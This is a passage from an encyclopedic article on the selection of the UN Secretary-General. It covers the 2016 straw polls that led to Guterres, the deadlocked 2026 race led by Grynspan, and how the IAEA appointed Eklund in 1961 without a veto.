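| Early talks on the Assembly's appointment resolution | China, France, United Kingdom, United States | Abandoned |

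Liechtenstein and Costa Rica wanted a single seven-year term, mainly to make the Secretary-General more independent. The Assembly could have written this into its appointment resolution, but only if governments agreed on the text before the Council named someone, so the proposal depended on another one for early talks. Four permanent members warned that such talks would be divisive, while Russia said it would not stand in the way. When the Council decided, it went from the last straw poll to the formal recommendation in a single day, so members who had wanted to discuss the length of the term had no time to do so.

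The secrecy of the Council's straw polls drew the most criticism. Members had agreed in June to keep the results secret, but details of the first poll leaked almost at once. Koro Bessho, the Japanese ambassador who presided that month, raised the matter again four days later without success. In *Selection process for the Secretary-General of the United Nations*, Bessho (2017) gives two arguments for secrecy. A straw poll was an internal step towards a decision, like the drafting of any resolution, and publishing a poor result could humiliate a candidate. The second argument no longer held once the press was publishing every result, sometimes before the candidates had heard from their own governments. Sievers and Daws (2025) note in *Decisions to recommend appointments of Secretaries-General* that the media once got the figures wrong.

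Bessho himself proposed returning to official votes, as before 1981, but with published totals. He also wanted the Council to treat the introduction of coloured ballots as a procedural question, so that no permanent member could veto it. Some of Security Council Report's interviewees favoured formal votes for another reason: a permanent member would then have to take responsibility for a real veto.

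### The case for several names

The Non-Aligned Movement's proposal to send the General Assembly more than one name would have done the most to change the balance between the Assembly and the Security Council. Its legal basis is fairly good, because the Charter sets no number and resolution 11(I) merely calls a single name "desirable". The Assembly can also repeal that resolution, since it is the Assembly's own, as India and others have suggested. Opponents replied that asking the Council for more names would interfere with its responsibility under the Charter. That objection would be strong if the Assembly were ordering the Council to send more names, but the Assembly would only be requesting them.

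Opponents also warned that a Secretary-General might win by a few votes and then have to work with a divided organisation. Supporters answered that several earlier Secretaries-General had taken office after long fights in the Council and had quickly built working relations with all five permanent members. This is true, but those fights involved at most fifteen governments, while a contested Assembly vote would involve all 193.

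In practice, the Council also seldom has two candidates it could recommend. In the final polls of 2006 and 2016, only one person had nine votes and no red "discourage" vote. The Council came closer to having two in 1991. Boutros Boutros-Ghali and Bernard Chidzero tied in October, and no permanent member opposed either in a colour-coded ballot on 12 November. If the Council had sent both names, the Assembly might well have preferred Chidzero.

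In other years, a rule requiring two names would have forced the permanent members to drop their objections to somebody. They might have accepted each other's favourites, which would have given the Assembly a real choice, or added a second candidate whom nobody was likely to vote for.

### Thirteen candidates and six polls

Thirteen people ran, more than ever before. Seven were women, whereas governments are known to have put forward only three in all previous selections. Nine candidates came from Eastern Europe, and the rest from Argentina, Costa Rica, New Zealand and Portugal. Portugal's candidate, António Guterres, had been its prime minister and later spent ten years as UN High Commissioner for Refugees.

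Vesna Pusić of Croatia, Igor Lukšić of Montenegro and Christiana Figueres of Costa Rica withdrew during the polls. For the other candidates, the table gives the number of "encourage" votes in the first five polls and the full result on 5 October, in the order encourage, discourage, no opinion. The last column shows how many permanent members discouraged each candidate on 5 October, when they voted on red paper.

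| Candidate | 21 July | 5 Aug. | 29 Aug. | 9 Sept. | 26 Sept. | 5 Oct. | Red "discourage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, Portugal | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13–0–2 | 0 |
| Miroslav Lajčák, Slovakia | 7 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7–6–2 | 2 |
| Vuk Jeremić, Serbia | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7–6–2 | 3 |
| Irina Bokova, Bulgaria | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7–7–1 | 2 |
| Helen Clark, New Zealand | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6–8–1 | 3 |
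| Susana Malcorra, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5–7–3 | 1 |
| Kristalina Georgieva, Bulgaria | – | – | – | – | – | 5–8–2 | 2 |
| Danilo Türk, Slovenia | 11 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5–8–2 | 4 |
| Srgjan Kerim, Macedonia | 9 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5–9–1 | 3 |
| Natalia Gherman, Moldova | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3–11–1 | 3 |

Guterres led every poll and drew no "discourage" votes in the first poll, but the other candidates' totals swung in ways that baffled many of the diplomats involved. Lajčák went from two "encourage" votes to nine in little more than three weeks. Most of those interviewed thought the first poll best reflected governments' real views, because no member yet knew how the others would vote. Afterwards, members began voting tactically to help their favourites.

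The Council argued over when to bring in the red papers. Russia wanted them sooner, while some elected members wanted to wait because their own votes would count for less once everyone could see the likely vetoes. The Council held five polls on white paper first, which gave support for Guterres time to settle.

Two days after the fifth poll, Bulgaria dropped Bokova, the head of UNESCO, and nominated Georgieva, a vice-president of the European Commission. Bokova refused to withdraw, so the Council kept both on the ballot. Georgieva had her public hearing on 3 October and met the Council the next day. In the poll on 5 October, only five members encouraged her. Most governments had already made up their minds. Some Council members believed her poor result helped bring about the quick agreement on Guterres.

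In that last poll, thirteen members encouraged Guterres and none discouraged him. One permanent and one elected member had no opinion. Each of his nine rivals received at least one red "discourage" vote, for a total of 23. None of them had nine "encourage" votes, so all would have failed in a formal vote even without a veto. Malcorra, who had the fewest red votes, was four "encourage" votes short of nine.

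All fifteen ambassadors went out together to tell the press that they had chosen Guterres. The Council recommended him by acclamation on 6 October, and the Assembly appointed him on 13 October. Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, thought the choice might be the Council's best success in five years. Campaigners for a female Secretary-General were disappointed, as the highest-placed woman, Bokova, had come fourth.

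### Did the hearings choose Guterres?

Terlingen, whose essay is sympathetic to the campaign, doubts that Guterres would have won under the old procedure. Bokova was the presumed front-runner at the start of 2016. Guterres came from the wrong region, had a reputation for standing up for his views, and does not appear to have been the first choice of either Washington or Moscow. But he did well in the Assembly in April and led from the first poll in July. Power said the public sessions had "shaped perceptions" of the candidates. Her government had just helped choose the winner and had an interest in calling the process fair, but she had also seen every vote.

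The other reading is that the permanent members decided, as they always had, and Guterres was someone all five could accept. A Global Observatory article written on the day of the last poll agreed that the hearings had made the process more rigorous, but still placed the final decision with two or three countries. It rated Guterres's public performance as very solid, but noted that the polls did not perfectly match the quality of the performances. Syed, another supporter of the reforms, acknowledges that some people may think Guterres would have won under any procedure. Before the hearings, every government on the Council had already dealt with him as High Commissioner for Refugees.

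In early 2017 Security Council Report asked some 27 participants in the selection how the hearings had affected it. They generally agreed that the hearings had made it harder to choose a weak candidate or veto a strong one, but disagreed on whether Guterres would have won without the hearings.

The votes do not show whether the April hearings helped Guterres, because the Council held no poll before them. His lead in July could have come from his performance at the hearings or from a reputation he already had. He received two or three "discourage" votes in each of the next four polls, but these were cast on white ballots, which did not distinguish permanent members from elected ones. If some came from permanent members, those governments later gave way, possibly because they did not want to block such a clear favourite. If they all came from elected members, perhaps no permanent member ever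 opposed him and the hearings had no resistance to overcome.

Türk's result suggests that broad support after a hearing was not enough to win. He had eleven "encourage" votes in July, only one fewer than Guterres, but by October four of the five permanent members were voting to discourage him. His support had already fallen to seven in August, before the ballots distinguished permanent members' votes from the others, so it is unclear whether the permanent members drove his other supporters away or joined them in turning against him.

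Russia's behaviour is better evidence for the second reading. It publicly supported Eastern Europe's claim until the day before the decision, but did not threaten to veto all candidates from other regions. Several interviewees believed that such a threat, like the one China made on Asia's behalf in 2006, would have forced the Council to choose an Eastern European. In that case, Guterres's performance in the Assembly would have made no difference.

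Government records could help show which of the two readings is right. The State Department's telegrams from 1971 show whom the United States wanted and when its preference changed, and similar papers for 2016 may become public. If instructions from before 12 April already named Guterres as a preferred or acceptable candidate, the hearings probably did little for him. If they named him only afterwards, the hearings look much more important. Straw polls in the Assembly before and after the hearings would also have measured their effect, but the idea of polling the Assembly found little support.

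On present evidence, the hearings probably strengthened Guterres's lead and made it awkward to oppose him, but they worked only because no permanent member had a strong reason to stop him. Their effect on late candidates seems clearer. In 1953 and 1981 the Council turned to men who had not campaigned. Georgieva's failure suggests that this had become harder, although she also had to compete with another Bulgarian. The Assembly kept the hearings for 2026 in resolution 79/327, but they have not prevented a deadlock.

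### Reappointment in 2021

The new procedure made little difference when Guterres sought a second term. On 11 January 2021 he told the Assembly's president that he was available and offered to submit a vision statement and answer member states' questions, according to a letter from the United Nations (2021) to governments. A joint letter again invited nominations. Seven other people declared themselves candidates, including Rosalía Arteaga, who had briefly been president of Ecuador, but no government nominated any of them.

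A government that nominated a rival to Guterres in 2021 would have risked offending a Secretary-General who was likely to stay. By May all five permanent members supported him, as did the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement. The Council recommended him by acclamation on 8 June, and the Assembly reappointed him on 18 June.

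## The deadlocked selection of 2026

In May 2025, nineteen months before the end of António Guterres's second term, governments began negotiating the rules for choosing his successor. Many wanted to keep the public hearings held in 2016. They also wanted changes that the permanent members had refused that year, above all a deadline for nominations and a way for the General Assembly to give its opinion before the Security Council decided.

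### Resolution 79/327

A working group of the UN General Assembly, co-chaired by Romania and South Africa, drafted the new rules. The co-chairs began with a list of ambitious proposals, which gave them room to make concessions, and then produced five revised drafts. The Assembly adopted the final version, resolution 79/327, without a vote on 5 September 2025.

Paragraph 42, on the Secretary-General, mostly turns the practice of 2016 into written procedure. According to Security Council Report, governments added a few requirements because of problems that year. Candidates should say who is paying for their campaign, since richer ones might have an unfair advantage. A state must formally withdraw its candidate before it names another, which was unclear when Bulgaria named two. UN officials who run should consider suspending their work. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica took leave as head of UNCTAD,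 the UN's trade and development body, but Rafael Grossi of Argentina stayed on as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The permanent members opposed most of the larger changes, although France sided with the European Union on many points and helped to broker compromises. An early proposal would have had the Assembly hold a secret straw poll at the same time as the Council's and give the results only to the Council's president. The permanent members objected that a candidate who did poorly in the Assembly's poll but won the Council's recommendation would take office weakened. That risk was real, but it was also why the Council might have paid attention to the Assembly's opinion. In the final text, the Assembly's president merely promises to "engage closely" with member states. The negotiators also dropped a request to publish the Council's straw polls, a proposal for a single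 seven-year term, and a compromise of a four-year term renewable once.

The new resolution also shortened the job description. It dropped the managerial ability and diplomatic experience required in 2015 and lists only efficiency, competence, integrity and a commitment to the Charter. The permanent members argued that an open process would produce the best candidate. A diplomat from another country thought they had no use for a job description if they were going to choose the person themselves.

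### The joint letter of November 2025

The selection could not start without the joint letter inviting nominations, which all fifteen Council members again had to approve. On 3 October 2025 the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock of Germany, sent a draft to Russia, which held the Council presidency that month. Russia apparently did not pass it on. On 22 October Russia told the Council that the five permanent members had agreed on their own draft, closely modelled on the 2015 letter. The elected members had not seen it, and Denmark and others complained that they were being asked to endorse what the permanent five had already settled.

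The elected members then agreed on a common position, and Denmark negotiated for them. They won some changes of wording. Under the letter, candidates "should" disclose their funding, whereas the permanent members' draft had only invited them to, and governments are encouraged to "strongly" consider nominating women, which the United States had resisted. The elected members failed to get a flexible deadline of 1 April for nominations, or any mention of independence and international law among the qualities the job requires. The United States questioned several times whether a letter was necessary.

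The elected members also failed to remove a sentence, carried over from the 2015 letter, saying that meetings with candidates would be "without prejudice to those who do not participate". They thought candidates would take this to mean that they could skip the hearings. On 21 November Baerbock asked for several changes of her own, but the permanent members refused to reopen the text. Four days later, she and Michael Imran Kanu of Sierra Leone, the Council's president for November, signed the letter unchanged.

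In January Baerbock sent her own letter asking for nominations by 1 April. Governments did not have to comply, and six of the eleven candidates they eventually nominated entered after that date.

### The candidates and their hearings

| Candidate | Background | Entered | Withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | Head of the IAEA | 26 Nov. 2025 | |
| Michelle Bachelet, Chile | Former president and UN human rights chief | 2 Feb. 2026 | 19 Sept. |
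| Macky Sall, Senegal | Former president | 2 March | 17 Oct. |
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | Former vice-president, head of UNCTAD | 3 March | |
| Virginia Gamba, Argentina | Former senior UN official | 11 March | 25 March |
| María Fernanda Espinosa, Ecuador | Former foreign minister and Assembly president | May | 1 Dec. |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | Ambassador to the UN, former foreign minister | 15 June | |
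| Olara Otunnu, Uganda | Former foreign minister and senior UN official | 24 July | |
| Ivonne Baki, Ecuador | Former ambassador to the United States | 17 Aug. | |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | Former ambassador to the UN | 21 Oct. | |
| Feridun Sinirlioğlu, Turkey | Head of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe | About 1 Nov. | |

Seven of the eleven candidates came from Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments say it is their region's turn, and seven were women. Candidates do not need the support of their own government. Chile, Brazil and Mexico nominated Bachelet together, and when a new Chilean president withdrew his country's support in March, Brazil and Mexico kept her in the race. Burundi nominated Sall, and Tonga nominated Baki. Only the Maldives had nominated Gamba, so her candidacy ended when it withdrew the nomination after two weeks.

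The Assembly questioned the early candidates in April and June, and Council members met them privately between 30 June and 27 July. Bloomberg televised a town hall with six candidates on 23 July and asked people in the Assembly hall which candidate had convinced them most. Forty-nine per cent chose Rodrigues Birkett, 14 per cent chose Grynspan and 10 per cent chose Espinosa. Anyone in the hall could answer by scanning a code, so the survey did not measure what governments thought.

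### A candidate without a hearing

The day after the town hall, Uganda nominated Olara Otunnu, who had devised the Council's first survey of candidates in 1981. The first straw poll of 2026 was six days away, and the Assembly had not yet questioned him.

Baerbock wrote to the Council on 27 July, encouraging it to consider only people whom the Assembly had already heard. She offered Otunnu a hearing on 29 July, but he could not attend. The Council included him in the next day's poll anyway. Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026) says that several members, particularly permanent ones, argued for including him, while at least one warned that later candidates might also skip the hearings. The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency Group, which had campaigned for the 2015 reforms, protested that the candidates were no longer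 competing on equal terms.

In 2016 even Kristalina Georgieva, who entered a week before the last poll, had appeared before the Assembly first. But resolution 79/327 and the joint letter had both kept these hearings voluntary. In May 2026, Denmark, Greece and Latvia had tried to write the usual order into the Council's rules for the straw polls. Other members accepted only a vague reference to "previous practice", so Council members who disliked polling Otunnu had no rule to cite.

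### Ten straw polls

The Council never published its rules for the polls. Denmark, Greece and Latvia also wanted to publish the results, but several members refused, including some elected ones. Opposition had grown since 2016, when Russia was apparently the only member still blocking publication by the end. Each nominating state learns its own candidate's result and the highest and lowest scores, but not which candidates received them. After the tenth poll, the Council's president, the Latvian ambassador, told reporters only that it had taken place, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The totals leaked, as they had after every earlier round.

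In the first poll, on 30 July, Grynspan received ten "encourage" votes, Rodrigues Birkett nine and Grossi seven. Grynspan's total was a weak start for a leader compared with Guterres's twelve in 2016. The Security Council held four more polls on white paper by 7 October, and Grynspan led all but the one on 21 August, when Rodrigues Birkett had eight votes to her seven. Across seven candidates, "no opinion" votes fell from 36 in the first poll to 7 in the fifth, while "discourage" votes rose from 24 to 67. Part of the rise came from Baki, who received "discourage" votes from fourteen of the fifteen members, but members were also deciding against most of the other candidates.

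Some permanent members wanted to introduce colour-coded ballots in early October, but the elected members and Britain resisted, and the Council first used them in the sixth poll, on 16 October. At least two permanent members discouraged each of the seven candidates, and none had the required support (Associated Press, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*, ABC News, 2026). Sall withdrew the next day.

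In 2006 and 2016 the Council used red paper only in the last poll, to confirm that no permanent member opposed the favourite. In 2026 it used red paper while there was still no agreement, then went back to white because new candidates had entered. It postponed the seventh poll, planned for 23 October, by a week after the United Arab Emirates nominated Lana Nusseibeh, and then gave every member a white ballot. The eighth poll, on 5 November, was the first to include Feridun Sinirlioğlu and also used white paper. A permanent member that discourages a newcomer on red paper may find it awkward to change its mind later, so a white ballot gives the newcomer time to win governments over.

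The white ballots also made Grynspan's position look better than it was. *Costa Rica’s Grynspan extends lead in race* (Massoud, 2026) reported her rise from eleven "encourage" votes on 30 October to twelve on 5 November. When the Council used red ballots again on 20 November, she received ten, and two permanent members still opposed her. That day the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called on candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*). None did so before the next vote.

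The table shows the four leading candidates' results in the three colour-coded polls. Each entry gives the number of "encourage" votes, then the number of "discourage" votes and, in brackets, how many of the "discourage" votes came from permanent members.

| Candidate | 16 October | 20 November | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grynspan | 9–5 (2) | 10–4 (2) | 11–4 (2) |
| Nusseibeh | Not yet nominated | 7–6 (3) | 8–5 (1) |
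| Rodrigues Birkett | 8–6 (2) | 6–6 (2) | 8–5 (2) |
| Grossi | 8–6 (2) | 8–6 (3) | 7–8 (3) |

All these figures were leaked. AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives those for 30 November and Nusseibeh's for 20 November. The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026) gives Grynspan's result for 20 November, citing three diplomats who spoke to Reuters. The rest come from public tallies of the leaks.

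The Associated Press reported five "discourage" votes for Rodrigues Birkett on 30 November, while another tally gives seven. The difference does not affect her chances, because both agree that eight members encouraged her and that two permanent members were opposed. Agreement between news outlets is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them repeat figures from PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (Goldberg, 2026) and the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación both relied on it.

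### Who is blocking whom

No permanent member is known to have publicly confirmed how it voted. The leaks show how many permanent members oppose each candidate, but not which ones. On 30 November, three permanent members encouraged Grynspan and two discouraged her, according to La Nación's *Ventaja de Rebeca Grynspan en sondeos no impide que surja un candidato*. The tallies show the reverse for Grossi, with two in favour and three against. The five may be split into two camps, each rejecting the other's candidate, but the same totals could also result if one permanent member disliked both.

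Unconfirmed press reports attribute the remaining permanent-member vote against Nusseibeh to Britain. Human rights groups oppose her because of accusations that the United Arab Emirates has armed and financed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group implicated in atrocities in Sudan. Her government denies this, and she has promised to make ending the war a priority in her first hundred days.

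Some American Republicans have urged the Trump administration to veto Grynspan over her alleged support for abortion rights, but this does not show that the administration has opposed her. Former American diplomats guessed that Rodrigues Birkett's views on Israel and her good relations with China would lead to an American veto. Human rights campaigners have criticized Grynspan for not speaking up for Francesca Albanese, the UN's special investigator on Palestinian rights, when Costa Rica refused entry to Albanese, who was to receive an honorary degree there.

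Some permanent members may object to all the current candidates. Diplomats said as early as September that the five were unenthusiastic about the field and hoped for new candidates. On 25 October the Wall Street Journal's editorial board reported that the Trump administration was promoting Viktor Orbán, the former prime minister of Hungary, and that China and Russia were receptive. A Russian deputy foreign minister said none of the three countries would nominate him. France's foreign minister also rejected him, saying the post was not a consolation prize for a politician who had lost an election. Any American interest in Orbán would help explain why the United States was in no hurry to choose an official candidate, but the report relies on unnamed officials.

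The Lowy Institute's *Asking “who will be the next UN Secretary-General” is the wrong question* argues that the permanent members disagree less about the candidates than about what they want the job to be. If so, a new candidate would run into the same objections. But Nusseibeh's results suggest that the person matters too. Two permanent members encouraged her in both polls, and two others went from discouraging her to having no opinion on 30 November, within ten days, although the disagreements among the five had presumably not changed.

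The Council could force Grynspan's two opponents to use their vetoes or give way by holding a formal vote on her, as it did on Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. Nobody has tested whether this rule works for a secret ballot on a Secretary-General, and the country responsible would not have to attend the debate or identify itself. By 4 December the Council had not held a formal vote.

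### What the public candidacies changed

Two permanent members discouraged Grynspan in all three colour-coded rounds, although she had campaigned openly for nine months and had led nine of the ten polls. This does not support the general view among participants in the 2016 selection that public hearings had made it harder to veto a strong candidate. Secret ballots make it easy to block a candidate, because other governments can't hold a permanent member responsible if they don't know how it voted.

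Rodrigues Birkett performed well in public but did not win lasting support in the Council. The town hall may have helped her at first, since she was only one vote behind Grynspan a week later, but by 7 October she had fallen from nine "encourage" votes to five. Bachelet, a former president and probably one of the best-known candidates, fell from six "encourage" votes to one in three polls and withdrew.

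Nusseibeh's candidacy has weakened the conclusion, suggested by Georgieva's failure in 2016, that public hearings had made it harder for a late candidate to succeed. Nusseibeh entered three months after the town hall, and by the tenth poll fewer permanent members opposed her than opposed any other candidate. She may yet break the deadlock, as governments that opposed a closing date had hoped a late candidate could. But an open list also gives a permanent member that dislikes the current candidates a reason to keep blocking them and wait for others. A closing date would have removed that reason but might have left the Council with no acceptable candidate.

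The public process changed who ran and how much outsiders knew. In 1981 several people who wanted the job stayed out of sight until the two front-runners stood aside. In 2026 all eleven candidates had to publish their plans and disclose their funding, and anyone could follow the race. Women took the first three places in the tenth poll, whereas the best-placed woman in 2016 came fourth. Governments had been calling for a woman for years, so the new procedure doesn't fully explain this result, but it gave them an official text to cite when they nominated one.

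The campaign 1 for 8 Billion, in *UN Security Council conducts first straw poll*, reported considerable frustration that the Assembly still had no way to indicate its preference. It says most member states had supported the idea of an Assembly poll before the selection began. Security Council Report's interviewees seemed less keen by early 2026, partly because some feared a poll would bring the vote-trading common in other UN elections. Although a poll could not have overridden the two permanent members opposing Grynspan, it could have shown them how many governments they were frustrating, or shown that most governments preferred someone else.

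### No rule for a vacancy

If the Council does not agree by 31 December, Guterres's term will end without a successor, which has never happened. The Charter does not cover this situation. The clause in resolution 79/327 on an "unforeseen interruption" hardly fits a term that ends on schedule, and it would only lead to another selection under the rules that had failed.

According to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026), UN officials were drafting contingency plans by mid-November. Kirill Logvinov, a senior Russian diplomat, told the TASS news agency that the options included temporarily extending Guterres's term or naming another official. Some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general, the UN's most senior officials below Guterres, to act as caretaker while the Council continues its search, probably with new candidates.

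Governments have three precedents to choose from, and each raises a problem:

- **An acting Secretary-General.** U Thant took this role in 1961, but he was completing an existing term, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on him.
- **A short extension with the Council's consent.** In 1966 Thant said he did not want a second term. The Council recommended keeping him for a few weeks, the Assembly agreed, and he then changed his mind and stayed for another five years. Guterres has already served ten years, so governments would have to make clear that an extension was not a third term. He would also have to be willing.
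- **An extension by the Assembly alone.** The Assembly did this for Trygve Lie in 1950, but the end date in the Council's recommendation of Guterres undercuts the argument it used then.

The first two options need a Council recommendation, so any permanent member could veto the caretaker too. The five might accept a temporary appointment more easily because it would not commit them for five years. But they could also quarrel over the choice, especially if they expected the caretaker to stay for long or to become a candidate. An under-secretary-general could perhaps take charge without a formal appointment, though it is unclear who could authorize this after Guterres had left.

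Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told Reuters that as far as he could tell, nobody would be in charge on 1 January. The Council and the Assembly could keep meeting, and staff could continue much of their work, but nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget.

The delay would also change who votes. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave the Council on 31 December, and five other elected members replace them. Eight of the ten elected members encouraged Grynspan on 30 November, so at least three of the five leaving supported her. She would have to win over the newcomers or risk falling below nine votes, even if both permanent members stopped opposing her.

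Governments say they want to avoid a vacancy. Waltz said after the tenth poll that all fifteen members preferred to decide this year, but that the Council might have to make "contingency plans". The permanent members were due to meet on 1 December, and Liberia's ambassador, the Council's president for December, promised to help members agree. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which works to prevent conflict, had been fairly confident of a deal before Christmas, but by 4 December he thought a vacancy was growing more likely every day. He reported that most diplomats were concentrating on Grynspan and Nusseibeh, but that Council members' differences were still hard to resolve.

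### The tenth poll under other rules

The 30 November totals can be used to test how much of the deadlock comes from the veto and how much from a lack of support. The table counts each "encourage" as a vote in favour and each "discourage" as a vote against.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Nine votes, and one permanent member can block (the present rule) | Nobody |
| Nine votes, no veto | Grynspan |
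| Ten votes, no veto | Grynspan |
| Nine votes, and it takes two permanent members to block | Nobody |
| Nine votes, and it takes three permanent members to block | Grynspan |
| Eight votes, and it takes two permanent members to block | Nusseibeh |

Grynspan had eleven votes, so without a veto she would win under the present threshold of nine or a two-thirds threshold of ten. She would also win if blocking a candidate required three permanent members, because only two opposed her.

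Requiring two permanent members to block a candidate, instead of one, would not have broken the deadlock. The two permanent members opposed to Grynspan could still have blocked her. Only one opposed Nusseibeh, but she was one vote short of the nine she needed. If the Council had also lowered the threshold to eight, a bare majority, Nusseibeh would have won, even though three more members supported Grynspan.

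The two earlier colour-coded polls give similar results. Grynspan had nine votes on 16 October and ten on 20 November, with two permanent members against her both times. Under a nine-vote threshold, she would have won both polls if there had been no veto, or if it had taken three permanent members to block a candidate. If the Council had required ten votes, she would have fallen short in October. If two permanent members had been enough to block a candidate, nobody would have won either poll.

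These recounts use votes cast under the present rules, and members would have voted differently under others. A permanent member that can block a candidate alone doesn't need to persuade anyone else. Without a veto, Grynspan's two opponents would have had to look for allies among the elected members, and she would have lost if three of her eleven supporters had changed sides. Some of those supporters may also have encouraged her because their votes had no effect while two permanent members were blocking her. If blocking a candidate required two permanent members, they would probably trade favours, each helping to stop the candidate the other liked least.

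Without the veto, the list of candidates would have been different too. Under a nine-vote rule, the Council could have recommended Grynspan on 16 October. The United Arab Emirates nominated Nusseibeh five days later, when it was clear that two permanent members opposed Grynspan and the race was still open.

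## Agency heads chosen without a veto: the IAEA and the OPCW

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) appoint their heads in much the same way as the UN, except that no state has a veto. In both, a smaller body of governments chooses a candidate and the full membership must agree. The IAEA, based in Vienna, sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The OPCW, based in The Hague, does similar work under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The Soviet Union could not stop the IAEA's second head from taking office in 1961, and the United States could not stop its fourth from staying on in 2005. But in 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed the head of the OPCW three years before his term ended.

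### How the IAEA appoints its Director General

Under Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the Director General is "appointed by the Board of Governors with the approval of the General Conference" for a four-year term. The Statute does not limit the number of terms, and only six people have held the post since 1957.

The Board has 35 members with one vote each. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member in any region that the ten do not cover. The General Conference, made up of all member states, elects the other 22.

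Under the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority, but it may require a two-thirds majority for additional categories of questions. The *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two thirds for the choice of Director General and count only votes for and against. If all 35 members vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, and 12 opponents can block. If five abstain, the candidate needs 20 votes, and 11 opponents can block. The General Conference then approves the appointment by simple majority.

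Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids the Director General to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence him, much as Article 100 of the UN Charter does for the Secretary-General. But it also makes him "subject to the control of the Board of Governors". The Charter has no such clause, so on paper the Director General is less independent than the Secretary-General.

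By 1991 all three Directors General had come from the United States or Sweden. The Philippines took up the complaint of the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus, in a debate reproduced in the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991). Its delegate accepted that there was "no official veto" in the Board, but said that nothing important could pass without the designated members, most of which were developed countries. The arithmetic partly supports him, since 13 of the Board's 35 members are designated, one more than it takes to block a candidate. But they would have to vote together, and both superpowers were among them.

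The Philippines also proposed a limit of two consecutive terms, but Poland's delegate saw no reason to stop a Director General from serving several. The Board declined to bind itself to a policy and approved only a sequence of steps for the next selection.

### Sigvard Eklund and the Soviet Union, 1961

The IAEA's first Director General, Sterling Cole, was an American, and the Soviet Union thought the West owed it a concession for accepting him. According to Vasily Emelyanov, the Soviet delegate, the Soviet Union, the United States, France and India had agreed in 1957 on a Swede, Harry Brynielsson, before the United States went back on the agreement and put Cole forward. The Soviet bloc accepted Cole so that the new agency could start work without a quarrel.

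For the second appointment, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, Moscow at first wanted a troika like the one it was proposing for the UN, headed by a Bulgarian. When that failed, it supported Sudjarwo, an Indonesian ambassador. Western governments wanted Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist who had directed research at his country's atomic energy company and had run a large UN conference on nuclear energy in 1958.

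The Board, which then had 23 members, voted in June 1961. Sudjarwo lost the first ballot by 8 votes to 13, with 2 abstentions. Thailand and the Philippines then switched to Eklund, and the Board appointed him by 17 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions.

The General Conference took up the appointment on 3 October, two weeks after Dag Hammarskjöld's death. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1961) covers the morning's debate, in which Emelyanov called Eklund a representative of NATO. Sweden was neutral, but Emelyanov argued that its government had not nominated Eklund and that the request for him came from the United States and its allies. He said Eklund had told him in Moscow that he would take the job only with both American and Soviet support. He also read from a Swede's letter reporting an accusation that Eklund had given a Swedish atomic invention to a Briton. France's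 delegate called the letter defamatory and said nobody could verify it in time.

Eleven African and Asian states made a milder proposal, asking the Board to reconsider. Several of them praised Eklund, but the eleven argued that a Director General needed the cooperation of all the main groups of countries and that Eklund would start without it. Poland's delegate went further and predicted that the agency would disintegrate unless the choice was unanimous. Soviet delegates had made the same argument for the veto at the UN in 1950.

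The IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1961) contains the afternoon's replies. Canada's delegate said his government wanted to work with the Soviet Union but would not accept an "irrational veto" of a qualified man because he came from a developed European country. Morocco's delegate answered that the West would not always have the votes. More African countries were about to become independent, he said, and Western governments would surely protest if a new majority one day outvoted them just as mechanically. He had identified a real weakness of majority rule, which protects whoever can assemble the most votes, as the United States could in 1961.

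The proposal to delay lost by 42 votes to 22, with 3 abstentions. Poland's delegate pointed out that Eklund would have failed on those figures if the rule had required two thirds, which would have taken 43 votes. But when the Conference voted on the appointment, Eklund won almost three quarters of the votes cast, 46 to 16 with 6 abstentions. Senegal and Ethiopia voted for delay and then for Eklund. Senegal's delegate explained that he did not want to leave the agency without a head for a year.

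Emelyanov walked out, declaring that his government would not deal with Eklund and that he himself would not even answer Eklund's letters. Moscow had treated Trygve Lie the same way, and Lie had resigned within two years, but Eklund stayed in office for twenty. Fischer recounts that the Soviet Union soon dropped its hostility and fully supported Eklund's reappointment in 1965, 1969, 1973 and 1977.

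A change in Soviet policy was probably the main cause of this. In 1961 Soviet diplomats described the IAEA's inspections as a spider's web that capitalists had spun to throttle nuclear progress in developing countries. By 1963 Moscow shared the American view that the inspections were among the agency's main tasks. Eklund also gave the superpowers little to object to. When a political dispute broke out, he was often content, at least at first, to let Washington and Moscow settle it, and observers likened the IAEA of the later 1960s to a "superpower condominium", meaning joint rule by the two.

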